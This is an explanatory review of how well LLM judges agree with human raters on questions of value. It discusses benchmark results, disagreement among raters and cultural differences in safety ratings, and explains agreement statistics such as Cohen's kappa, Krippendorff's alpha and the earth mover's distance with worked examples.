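# How agreement between automated judges and human raters varies across value domains

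## What does it mean for an automated judge to agree with people about values?

An automated judge is a large language model that scores, labels or compares texts in place of a human rater. Answers to open questions can't be checked against an answer key, and human grading is slow and costs money, so developers increasingly have another model grade them. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, trace the practice to MT-Bench, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) that Lianmin Zheng and colleagues released in 2023. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that strong judges in that work agreed with human preferences on general chat tasks more than 80% of the time. That average does not show whether judges and people also agree when grading depends on a value judgment, such as whether a junior employee was too blunt with a manager or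 whether a joke does harm.

### What a judge receives and returns

An automated judge receives an instruction, a rubric, a text and sometimes a reference answer. The instruction sets the task, such as rating one reply or picking the better of two. The rubric gives the written criteria and scale, for instance from 1 for a rude reply to 5 for a fully courteous one. The judge returns a score, a label or a preference and, if the prompt asks for it, an explanation or suggestions for improvement. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) describe the process similarly in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* and note that several judges can work together as a jury.

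The wording of a judge's rubric can affect how well it agrees with people. Chehbouni and colleagues compared how later papers presented the criterion "fluency" to their judges when using SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries with human ratings. The original raters had scored the quality of individual sentences from 1 to 5 while viewing five summaries at once. One later paper gave its judge a scale of 1 to 3 and its own criteria, including spelling and word choice. Another described the bottom of the scale as "disfluency", a term for disordered speech, and a third gave no definition. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of long financial tasks, the correlation between the judge and human graders rose from 0.20 to 0.62 when the judge had a rubric.

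Automated judges' verdicts have several uses, of which benchmarks are the most visible. *PLawBench* (2026), a test of legal work, had three legal experts grade each response in a validation exercise. It then compared three candidate judges with the experts and chose the closest match, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. Safety tests use judges to decide whether a model's reply is dangerous or offensive. Developers also use judges to label training data and to supply the preferences from which another model learns, so a judge's leanings can pass into the model it helps to train.

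### Values, and the frameworks for sorting them

In *Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide a person's life. A value domain is a group of questions about one kind of value, such as hierarchy, individualism, emotion or harm. It differs from a task, which is the work a model does. Hierarchy can matter in a task that nobody thinks of as moral. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Korean professional emails, which often open with a remark on the season or the weather when the recipient ranks above the writer. A judge whose rubric rewards brevity could mark such an opening down as padding.

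Studies of judges and values borrow their categories from a few older frameworks. Schwartz's theory has ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranges them in a circle, with compatible goals side by side and conflicting ones opposite. The circle reduces to two dimensions, self-enhancement (power, achievement) versus concern for others (benevolence, universalism), and openness to change versus conservation. Evidence for this structure comes from samples in 67 nations. A later version has 19 values and a questionnaire of 57 short portraits, which respondents rate from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) gave that questionnaire to six language models. The results show which values a model expresses when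 it answers for itself or for an assigned persona, but not how it grades other texts.

Geert Hofstede's *The 6D model of national culture* places countries on scales of roughly 0 to 100 for individualism, power distance, masculinity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. Power distance is how far the less powerful members of an institution accept and expect that power is distributed unequally. Individualism is how far people feel independent of larger groups, and Hofstede insists that it does not mean egoism.

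Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists developed, sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Its questionnaire measures how much weight a person gives to each.

Researchers for the World Values Survey have polled people in more than 120 countries since 1981, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey*. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used such polls to map societies along two axes, which are explained in the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023). The first, from traditional to secular-rational values, measures the importance of religious doctrine. The second, from survival to self-expression values, measures how free people are from obligations to kin when planning their lives.

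Hofstede's scores and the Inglehart–Welzel map both give each country a single position, and the main objection to them is that a country does not have a single culture. Bradley Kirkman, Vas Taras and Piers Steel pooled 558 studies of work-related values from 32 countries. More than 80% of the differences in values lay within countries and only about 20% between them, according to Cultural Detective's *Biggest Culture Gaps Within Not Between Countries*. Gerhart and Fang had reached a similar result in 2005 from Hofstede's own data, according to *How much does national culture constrain organizational culture*. Hofstede acknowledges the variation and offers his maps only as rough "climate maps". Oh and colleagues apply the objection to language models, observing that a chatbot that discusses gun control in terms of individual liberty takes a recognisably American position that many Americans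 reject. Country averages still differ, and researchers can learn something from them, but a judge that reproduces a national average may agree with relatively few of the people who live there.

### Amount, direction and company

An automated judge may differ between domains in how often it disagrees with people, in which direction it disagrees, and in which people it agrees with. A single overall agreement rate can hide all three differences. Suppose a judge labels 1,000 replies acceptable or unacceptable. For 500 of them, the question is whether the reply contains a threat, and the judge matches the human label 95% of the time. For the other 500, the question is whether the reply shows an elder enough respect, and the judge matches 65% of the time. Overall, it matches on 800 replies, or 80%, the same figure that made automated judges popular, but 175 of the 200 disagreements concern respect.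 The overall rate also depends on the mix of items. With 900 threat items and 100 respect items, the same judge would score 92%.

Agreement is 65% whichever way those 175 disagreements go, but their direction affects how often the judge rejects replies overall. If they split evenly between replies the judge wrongly accepts and replies it wrongly rejects, its overall rejection rate is about the same as people's. If in every one the judge rejects what people accept, it rejects 35 percentage points more of the respect items than they do. One-sided errors do occur. The judge in *FrontierFinance* consistently gave higher marks than human graders, even with a detailed rubric. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge and the human labels agreed on 102 of 105 responses about whether a description was faithful, but the judge had labelled every response faithful and so missed all three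 inaccuracies that people found.

The 65% may also be an average over people who disagree with one another. It could combine 90% agreement with the younger half of the raters and 40% with the older half. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found a large gap between two groups of raters in SummEval, where three experts and five crowdworkers had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The scores of one judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.55 on average and with the crowdworkers' at 0.04. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated with those of the other four at about 0.62, so they were not answering at random. From the smallest model to one 64 times its size, agreement with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while agreement with the crowdworkers stayed near zero. Narayanan tested one family of models on one dataset and could not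 identify the cause. The experts had also seen each other's first-round scores before their second round, while the crowdworkers had not. These ratings concern summaries rather than moral questions, but they show that this judge's measured agreement with people depended heavily on which panel it was compared with.

### JUDGE-BENCH

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024; revised June 2025) presents JUDGE-BENCH, the broadest comparison of judges across tasks. The benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items that people had already judged. The tasks are grammatical and conversational acceptability, reasoning, planning, toxicity and safety, dialogue, translation, summarisation and instruction following. Eleven models served as judges, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and several Mistral models. They received the same instructions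 as the original raters where those instructions were still available.

For labels the researchers used Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is what chance would give and 1 is perfect agreement. For graded scores they used Spearman's rank correlation. GPT-4o averaged 0.28 on the former and 0.50 on the latter, but its results were scattered widely around those averages:

| Dataset | What people judged | Measure | GPT-4o | One human against the pooled ratings |
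|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, natural items | which of two outputs follows an instruction | kappa | 0.84 | – |
| QAGS | whether a summary is factually consistent | kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| ToxicChat | toxicity and jailbreak attempts in user prompts | kappa | 0.49 | – |
| Medical-safety | severity of medical queries, risk of the answers | kappa | 0.01 | – |
| DICES-990 | safety of a chatbot's reply | kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |
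| Recipe-generation | quality of machine-written recipes | correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| WMT 2020, English–German | quality of a translation | correlation | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| WMT 2023, English–German | quality of a translation | correlation | 0.22 | – |

Agreement varied almost as much within a task as between tasks. GPT-4o's kappa ranged from moderate to worse than chance across ToxicChat, Medical-safety and DICES, which are all toxicity and safety datasets. On instruction-following items that researchers built to fool judges, its kappa dropped from 0.84 to 0.58, and Mixtral-8x22B's dropped from 0.72 to 0.20. Asking the judges to reason step by step did not consistently improve agreement.

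On Medical-safety, GPT-4o gave a usable answer only about a third of the time, and the researchers replaced the unusable ones with random labels, so its score of 0.01 mostly reflects refusals and stray explanations. DICES gives better evidence of how GPT-4o judges safety, because it nearly always answered. The judges chose "Unsafe" or "Unsure" rather than calling anything "Safe". Human raters of DICES agree poorly with each other, which would pull a judge's kappa towards zero, but a kappa below zero suggests that the judge leans in one direction.

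Bavaresco and colleagues also report that every judge's graded scores correlated better with non-experts' ratings than with experts'. This seems to contradict Narayanan, but JUDGE-BENCH mostly compares datasets rated by experts with different datasets rated by non-experts, so the tasks differ as well as the raters. In the part of DICES that both groups labelled, GPT-4o did about equally badly with each (−0.20 with experts, −0.22 with crowdworkers). Narayanan had both panels rate the same summaries, which gives better evidence about whom a judge agrees with, though only for summaries.

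The JUDGE-BENCH paper advises validating a judge against human labels for the particular task before using it. Its judges date from 2024, and better models have since made that advice partly obsolete. Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges, including the strongest public models of April 2026, on three benchmarks. On JudgeBench (unrelated to JUDGE-BENCH), whose items have objectively correct answers, GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.31 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.88. On MT-Bench, where the standard is the preferences of human experts, the same two models scored 0.45 and 0.49, and no judge passed 0.51. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 brought no consistent gain over older judges in rating code summaries, code readability and the notes programmers attach to their changes. Questions of value have no answer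 key, so the results on preferences and ratings are probably the better guide to them.

### From task to value

The JUDGE-BENCH table is not enough to conclude that automated judges are good at facts and bad at harm, because agreement can vary widely even when the value being judged stays the same. Two of its rows concern the quality of English-to-German translation, yet GPT-4o's correlation with human raters falls from 0.63 on the 2020 data to 0.22 on the 2023 data. Professional translators scored news translations from 0 to 6 in 2020, while professionals and semi-professionals scored a different set of texts on a sliding scale from 0 to 100 in 2023. If such differences can cut agreement by two thirds, a gap of similar size between a politeness dataset and a harm dataset is weak evidence that judges handle the two values differently.

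Some questions are also harder for both people and judges to agree on. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people and a judge scored the same submissions with the same rubrics. Agreement among the people, and between the people and the judge, was highest on an image-generation task with an external target to match and lower on two open-ended tasks. If a judge agrees with people less about emotion than about harm, that might therefore mean only that people agree less with each other about emotion.

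To show that differences in agreement come from the value itself, a study would have to vary the value while keeping the judge, the raters, the scale and the style of rubric the same. It would also have to compare the judge's agreement with people in each domain with the agreement among people on the same items. JUDGE-BENCH uses the same judges across its tasks but keeps little else constant. It is also almost entirely in English, and apart from toxicity and safety, its tasks barely involve values.

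## Why do human raters disagree, and should their disagreement be kept?

People who grade the same text often disagree. *Bridging the Gap* (Muscato, Li and colleagues, 2025) used three English datasets of hateful, offensive and abusive language, in which all raters chose the same label for 69%, 42% and 86% of the items respectively. Researchers who build such datasets usually keep the majority's label and discard the rest. A developer who tests an automated judge on the data then counts the judge as wrong whenever it disagrees with the majority. Whether this is fair depends on why the raters disagreed.

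### Sources of disagreement

Some disagreement comes from careless raters, who hurry, click the wrong button or answer the same question differently on different days. In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025) list inconsistency and perfunctory work among the causes of disagreement unrelated to a rater's point of view. A model trained on individual raters' labels may learn these errors as if they were opinions.

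Other disagreements come from the text. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, asked people which medical relation a sentence expresses between two marked terms. One sentence describes a shortage of antibiotics during the Second World War and the use of DDT against the insects that carry typhus. Raters disagreed about how it relates antibiotics to typhus. A close reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, since otherwise the shortage would not matter, but the sentence does not state this. Nobody disagreed about a sentence that plainly calls antibiotics the first treatment for typhus.

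Instructions can also cause disagreement. Aroyo and Welty's raters had to choose between "cause", defined as something sufficient to produce the condition, and "side effect", defined as a condition that may arise from a drug. Neither experts nor laypeople could tell which of the two a given sentence expressed.

Raters can also read carefully, understand the instructions and still disagree because they value different things. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of Twitter posts from vulnerable groups in Chicago. Community members flagged more posts as aggressive than student raters did, because they wanted to protect their own neighbours. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) reports differences by gender, age and education in how people rated politeness and offensiveness. Men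 rated Reddit comments slightly more offensive than women did (1.77 against 1.58 on a five-point scale), and age made a larger difference. One comment called women's studies "dumb". Raters under 30 gave it a 5, while most of those over 50 gave it a 1, though one rater in their early fifties also gave it a 5.

All of these causes look the same in the finished data, where each appears as a label that differs from the others. Aroyo and Welty tried to identify careless workers by measuring how closely each one's answers matched those of the whole crowd and of every other worker. They left out the least clear sentences so as not to penalise people who had drawn a hard batch. They classed workers as low quality if they consistently differed from the crowd and rarely agreed with anyone else. This method keeps a minority whose members agree among themselves, but it would discard a careful rater who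 is the only member of their group on the panel.

### What a majority vote hides

Suppose ten people rate a post that mocks a religious minority, and three of them belong to that minority. All three call the post hateful, and so does one of the other seven. The dataset records the majority label, "not hateful", by six votes to four. Careless rating or an ambiguous joke could produce the same split, so the count alone doesn't show why the raters disagreed.

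Majority voting works well against careless mistakes. If each rater independently picks the right answer 80% of the time, a majority of eleven picks it about 99% of the time. Adding raters doesn't help the religious minority, though, because a larger panel with the same proportions only makes it more certain that the minority will be outvoted on every post of this kind.

When raters disagree, the label depends on whom the researchers recruit. HS-Brexit, the hate speech dataset that Muscato and colleagues used, has six raters. Three are Muslims or first- or second-generation immigrants to Britain, and three are researchers with a Western background. When the two groups split three against three, adding one rater from either group could decide the label.

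Some disagreement between raters disappears before their labels are combined. Munir and colleagues reviewed 346 papers on data labelling from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025. They report that crowdworkers often feel they must guess what the client wants, because platforms and clients can reject work that deviates from instructions and withhold payment. The review makes a good case that this pressure exists but does not measure how many labels change because of it.

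### The perspectivist argument

Perspectivism is the view that disagreement between raters can be information to keep, not only error to average away. In an early version of this view, Aroyo and Welty attacked seven "myths" of human annotation: that every example has one correct interpretation, that disagreement is bad, that detailed guidelines help, that one rater is enough, that experts are better, that all examples count equally, and that labels stay valid forever.

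The researchers recorded how many workers chose each relation instead of assigning a single label. The distribution of answers became stable at around 15 workers per sentence. In most projects, a single person labelled more than 90% of the examples. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018), a later account of their method, gives small panels and majority votes as the two reasons datasets usually fail to capture disagreement.

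Aroyo and Welty's most surprising result is that the crowd was slightly more accurate than medical experts (0.81 versus 0.79). Experts tended to mark relations that they knew to be true but that the sentence did not state, while laypeople read more literally. But calculating those accuracies required some standard of correctness, which is hard to reconcile with Aroyo and Welty's claim that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative". Their examples, mostly ambiguous medical sentences, show that one label can be too few, but are much less useful for deciding what to do when people understand a text in the same way and judge it differently.

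In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) turned the idea into a programme for machine learning in general and distinguished two forms of it. Weak perspectivists collect many opinions and then combine them into one label, while strong perspectivists keep every label through training and testing. The weak form can therefore produce the same kind of single label as before, though from a larger or better-chosen panel.

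Basile and colleagues also reject a sharp line between subjective and objective questions, pointing out that agreement can be poor even in medicine. Specialists grading slides of ovarian cancer reached a kappa of only 0.25. But this example also supports the distinction. A tumour has a grade whether or not the doctors can see it, so their disagreement may call for better doctors or better slides, while no later test will reveal whether a joke was really too rude. Basile and colleagues acknowledge that their programme has drawbacks. Using several raters costs more than using one, standard training methods are designed for a single label, and without one it is harder to say how well a model performs.

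Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, calls plausible differences between labels "human label variation" because "disagreement" suggests that only one side can be right. She reserves "error" for things like slips of attention. She accepts a single label where people largely agree, as on whether an image contains a bird, but people often agree less about language. She cites a study that found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data. Some researchers remove the items on which raters disagree, but this wastes data and can make models worse. Plank acknowledges that nobody has a reliable way to tell errors from real variation. This is the main practical weakness of the perspectivist position, because a dataset that keeps every label also keeps the errors.

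### The case for prescriptive labels

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that whether to keep raters' disagreement depends on what the labels are for. Under what they call the descriptive paradigm, researchers ask raters for their own views, as in a survey. Under the prescriptive paradigm, researchers write one view into the guidelines and ask raters to apply it even if they disagree with it.

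The difference can be very large. Röttger and colleagues divided 60 people at random into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

| Group | What the raters received | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | the question whether they personally found the post hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | the question whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
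| Control | the prescriptive question with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group's result matters most for rubric writers. A short definition did not make people apply a common standard, and they seem to have relied on their own views instead.

Prescriptive labels have advantages. A social media company has to apply its content policy in the same way to everyone, and a model that reflects conflicting opinions about hate is of little use for that. Disagreement also becomes easier to interpret, because either a rater has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap, and the company can correct both. Users can also inspect the chosen view and quote a written rule they object to, whereas a majority label depends on the views of whoever was on the panel. But someone has to decide which view goes into the guidelines, and may leave minorities out of that decision.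 Even long guidelines, such as the 300 pages Facebook's moderators had in 2021, don't cover every case.

Aroyo and Welty object that, in their experience, detailed guidelines remove disagreement without improving quality, because they force raters into choices they do not believe in. Under one project's guidelines, raters had to treat geographic relations as fixed, and so had to mark Monica Lewinsky as located in Washington in a sentence about her getting away from it. The objection is fair when a label is supposed to report what a text means. It has less force against a content policy, which sets out what a platform will allow rather than what everyone thinks. High agreement then shows that raters applied the policy consistently, though not that the policy is a good one. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) reports that most projects do not record which guideline led to which label, and proposes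 that raters note the guideline each time so that others can check how they applied it.

### Keeping the disagreement in the data

Researchers can keep the variation at several levels of detail. Suppose five raters are asked whether a post is hateful and answer no, no, yes, yes and no. The usual dataset stores only the majority answer, "no". An unaggregated dataset stores all five answers, preferably with some information about who gave them. A soft label stores the share of each answer, 60% no and 40% yes, which a model can learn to predict. Soft labels show how divided the raters were but not which raters gave which answer. To capture that, researchers model individual raters or estimate a separate average for each group, as Mehrotra and colleagues do.

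In *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) report on a competition that tested both soft labels and individual predictions, using four datasets on sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and whether one statement follows from another. Systems had to predict the label distribution for each item in one task and each rater's answer in the other. For labels without an order, the organisers scored distributions by adding up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. If raters split 60/40 and a system predicts 90/10, the distance is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. For graded scales, they used a measure that also accounts for how far off a prediction is, so predicting a 5 when everyone chose 6 is penalised less than predicting a 1.

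Fifteen teams took part. The winning system, Opt-ICL, was a language model trained on more than 40 datasets in which raters often disagreed, and then on the competition's own data. Its prompt included as many of a rater's earlier answers as would fit. It predicted individual raters' sarcasm scores with an average error of 15.6% of the scale, compared with 23.9% for a baseline that always gave the most frequent answer. On irony, it got 28.9% of the individual labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for the baseline. No other team beat the irony baseline by a significant margin. So individual raters' answers are partly predictable, but some remain hard to predict even for the best system.

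Past answers helped Opt-ICL predict a rater's labels far more than demographic details did, which made almost no difference. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) also predicted each rater's label from past answers, then combined the predictions into soft labels; their system came second overall. Smaller models, however, sometimes did better when given a rater's nationality and ethnicity. Every rater in the test also appeared in the training data, so the competition does not show whether any system could predict the labels of a new rater.

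One of the datasets, VariErr NLI, also shows a way to separate variation from error. Four raters labelled each item and explained their choices, then judged whether each label and its explanation were valid. If a label makes sense once the rater has explained it, it is probably not an error. The procedure takes a lot of work, and the dataset covers only 500 items.

### How much of the disagreement is cultural?

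It is still unclear how much of people's disagreement about harm comes from culture. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched for safety datasets that record both where raters come from and their demographic details, and found that only eight of 1,062 candidate records qualified.

Three of the eight datasets come up often in research on judges. DICES-990 contains 990 conversations with a chatbot, and an average of about 52 raters from the United States and India judged the safety of each. In D3CODE, about 4,300 raters in 21 countries, balanced by age and gender within each cultural region, judged whether short texts were offensive. PRISM has about 1,300 participants born in 69 countries, each of whom rated their own conversations with language models. Since nobody else rated the same conversations, PRISM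 can show that groups give different ratings on average, but not that two people disagree about the same text.

Saakyan and colleagues analysed the ratings with a multilevel model, a regression that allows for differences between individual raters and between items as well as between groups. In its fullest additive form it reads:

Hᵢⱼ = β₀ + zoneᵢ + ethnicityᵢ + ageᵢ + genderᵢ + uᵢ + vⱼ + εᵢⱼ

- Hᵢⱼ is the harmfulness rating that rater i gives to item j.
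- β₀ is the starting level, the average rating for a chosen reference group.
- The zone term is the amount by which raters from one cultural zone rate higher or lower on average than those from the reference zone. The zones are groups of countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map, such as Latin America or Catholic Europe.
- The ethnicity, age and gender terms do the same for demographic groups.
- uᵢ is the rater's personal strictness, after the model has allowed for the groups they belong to.
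- vⱼ is the severity of the item, or how harmful raters in general find it.
- εᵢⱼ is whatever remains, such as a slip or one person's particular reaction to one text.

For yes-or-no ratings, they used a version of the model that predicts the odds of an "unsafe" answer. In six of the eight datasets, adding the zone term improved the predictions of a model that already included demographics.

| Dataset | What raters judged | Zone adds to demographics? | Rater variance explained by zone alone | Items unsafe for exactly one quadrant |
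|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | generated images | no | 2.6% | 13.9% |
| CulturalFrames | stereotypes in generated images | yes | 18.4% | – |
| PRISM | own conversations with a model | yes | 1.4% | – |
| DICES-990 | chatbot conversations | yes | 7.6% | 13.1% |
| NLPositionality | hate speech | no | 1.7% | 11.1% (1 of 9 items) |
| D3CODE | offensive texts | yes | 5.2% | 10.9% |
| CREHate | hate speech | yes | 0.4% | 11.1% |
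| Severity | types of harmful content | yes | 3.3% | 3.0% (2 of 66 items) |

On average, the zone explained only about 5% of rater variance, which measures how much people differ in general strictness. Most of the difference in strictness is therefore between people from the same zone, much as surveys find more variation in work values within countries than between them. The 5% may be an overestimate because it depends heavily on CulturalFrames, where raters from each culture judged their own set of images, so the effect of culture is hard to separate from the effect of the images. Without that dataset, the average is about 3%. Two of the six positive results, CulturalFrames and D3CODE, also come from datasets that do not record ethnicity, so the apparent effect of zone there may be due to ethnicity.

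Culture may still matter despite these figures, because the zone term captures only whether a zone is stricter or more lenient overall. If people in one zone object more to blasphemy and less to swearing than people elsewhere, the two differences can cancel out and leave the term close to zero.

To look at individual items, Saakyan and colleagues sorted raters into four quadrants of the same map, by whether their country leans traditional or secular and towards survival or self-expression. They counted a quadrant for an item only if it had at least three ratings that did not all come from one gender, one age group or, where the data allowed the check, one ethnicity. For each quadrant, they estimated the probability that most people in it would call the item unsafe, assuming beforehand that every rate of "unsafe" answers was equally likely. They then multiplied each quadrant's probability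 by the probabilities that each of the others would not call the item unsafe. They called an item "culturally sensitive" if this product exceeded 0.5 for exactly one quadrant.

If two of three raters in one quadrant call a text unsafe and none of three in another do, the probability of an "unsafe" majority is about 0.69 in the first quadrant and 0.06 in the second. The probability that only the first has an "unsafe" majority is then 0.69 × 0.94, or about 0.64, so two votes are enough for the text to count as culturally sensitive.

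By this test, roughly 10% of items were unsafe for exactly one quadrant. One was a D3CODE comment attacking the Roman Catholic Church. All five raters from the traditional, self-expression quadrant found it offensive, but none of the eight from the secular, self-expression quadrant did. In D3CODE, DICES-990 and DIVE, raters from traditional, survival-oriented countries were most often the only ones to object, so a panel without them would miss most of these items.

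The share falls to about 3% if the product must exceed 0.7, and to 0.4% if it must exceed 0.9. Part of that drop is appropriate, since chance alone will sometimes divide a few raters along cultural lines. But most of these datasets also have too little data for a strict threshold. Even if all three raters in one quadrant call a text unsafe and all three in another call it safe, the product is only 0.88. In DICES-990, which has many raters per conversation and only two quadrants, 7.5% of items pass the 0.7 threshold. A reasonable estimate for datasets like these is between 3% and 10%.

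### Scoring a judge against one label

If raters split 60/40 on every item, a judge that always matches the majority label gets a perfect score while disagreeing with 40% of the individual answers. A judge that always gives the minority answer scores zero, the same as one that misreads every text. On a culturally sensitive item, either answer contradicts most people in at least one quadrant, so scoring against a single label means choosing in advance which quadrants the judge should match. Saakyan and colleagues also found that language models did not reliably reproduce the quadrants' separate judgments, so the choice of label can favour some groups over others.

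The problem is much smaller with prescriptive labels. If raters mostly agreed when following detailed guidelines, and the judge is given the same guidelines, a mismatch is usually a mistake by the judge or a gap in the rules. When raters have given their own opinions, it is fairer to compare the judge with the distribution of their labels, or with each group of raters separately.

Differences in raters' values do not explain every poor score by an automated judge. GPT-4o did worse than chance on DICES-990 in JUDGE-BENCH, where the judges avoided calling anything "Safe". In Saakyan and colleagues' analysis of the same conversations, raters in the secular, self-expression quadrant found about 13% unsafe, and those in the traditional, survival quadrant found about 23% unsafe. The two groups therefore agreed that at least 64% were safe, and a judge that never answers "Safe" disagrees with the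 majority in both groups on those conversations.

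## How is agreement measured, and when does the number mislead?

The same answers from a judge and a human panel can show high agreement on one statistic and near-zero agreement on another. Measured agreement can also differ between two domains where the judge is equally good, because the raters, the mix of items or the number of raters per item differs.

### Statistics for labels

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. If a judge and a person label 100 replies acceptable or unacceptable and match on 90, it is 0.90. Some of those matches would occur even if both had ignored the text. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts them:

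κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Chance agreement equals the share of items the judge calls acceptable times the share the person calls acceptable, plus the same product for "unacceptable". If both raters use each label half the time, pₑ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Raw agreement of 0.90 then gives a kappa of 0.80, which means the raters achieved 80% of the possible improvement over chance.

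Plain kappa treats every mismatch as equally serious. On a five-point politeness scale, however, a 4 is closer to a 5 than a 1 is. Weighted kappa takes this into account:

κw = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ)

In this formula, oᵢⱼ is the share of items to which the judge gave grade i and the person gave grade j, eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, and wᵢⱼ is the penalty for that mismatch. The usual penalty is the square of the distance between the two grades, so a four-point mismatch counts sixteen times as much as a one-point mismatch.

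Both kappas compare two raters. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, even if some of them skipped items:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement between raters on the same item, and Dₑ is the disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. Menzner and Leidner (2026) explain in *Multi-Label Agreement* that researchers can choose how to measure the distance between two labels, so alpha also suits ordered grades and sets of labels. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at the chance level.

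### Statistics for scores and distributions

Pearson's correlation suits numerical scores. It divides the covariance of two sets of scores by the product of their standard deviations:

r = cov(X, Y) / (sX × sY)

The Pearson correlation between two sets of scores is 1 if they rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 if they have no straight-line relation, and −1 if one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises. JUDGE-BENCH uses the Spearman correlation, which is the same calculation on ranks.

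Intraclass correlation measures how reliable human scores are. In its simplest form it treats each score as the item's true score plus a random error. If V is the variance of the true scores and E the variance of the errors, then:

- for one rater, ICC₁ = V / (V + E)
- for the mean of n raters, ICCₙ = V / (V + E/n)

*SCRIBE* (2026) interprets two measures of agreement as expected correlations. The first is the correlation between two single raters, and the second is between the averages of two separate groups of n raters.

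The earth mover's distance compares two label distributions on an ordered scale. It is the amount of "earth" that someone would have to shift to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how far it has to move:

W = Σ |F(k) − G(k)|

F(k) is the share of the judge's answers at or below grade k, and G(k) is the same share for the human raters. If half the raters give a reply 1 and half give it 5, while the judge always gives it 3, every answer has to move two points for the distributions to match, so the distance is 2. A distance of zero means the distributions are identical.

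| Statistic | Suitable data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | any labels | includes matches by chance |
| Cohen's kappa | unordered labels, two raters | depends on how common each label is |
| Weighted kappa | ordered grades, two raters | same, and the choice of penalty changes the result |
| Krippendorff's alpha | several raters, missing labels | same as for kappa |
| Pearson's correlation | numerical scores | unaffected by a constant difference in strictness |
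| Intraclass correlation | scores from several people | falls if the items are too similar |
| Earth mover's distance | spread of answers on an ordered scale | does not show who gave which answer |

### Two domains with 90% raw agreement

Suppose an automated judge and a person each label 100 replies for respect towards elders and another 100 for threats, and they agree on 90 in each domain. The respect replies are evenly split between acceptable and unacceptable, but each rater calls 95 of the 100 threat replies acceptable.

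| | Respect | Threats |
|---|---|---|
| Both say acceptable | 45 | 90 |
| Only the person says acceptable | 5 | 5 |
| Only the judge says acceptable | 5 | 5 |
| Both say unacceptable | 45 | 0 |
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

For threats, chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, slightly higher than the observed agreement. The judge and the person each flagged five replies but never the same ones, which is the lowest agreement possible given how often each used the two labels.

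The same effect appears in real data. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026), two vets decided whether the left eyes of 60 dogs were healthy enough for breeding. They agreed on 53, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18 because they approved nearly all the dogs. When the researchers rearranged the data to split the 53 matches evenly between approvals and rejections, kappa rose to 0.77. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between raw and corrected agreement among safety judges.

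The problem can be worse when raters choose from a long list of labels. In an example from Menzner and Leidner, three people marked news sentences for 31 types of bias. For one sentence, the first person chose political and projection bias, while the other two chose unsubstantiated claims and word choice, and one of them added speculation. The first person shared no label with the others, yet average raw agreement was 89%, because all three left the other 26 types unmarked.

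### Is kappa too harsh?

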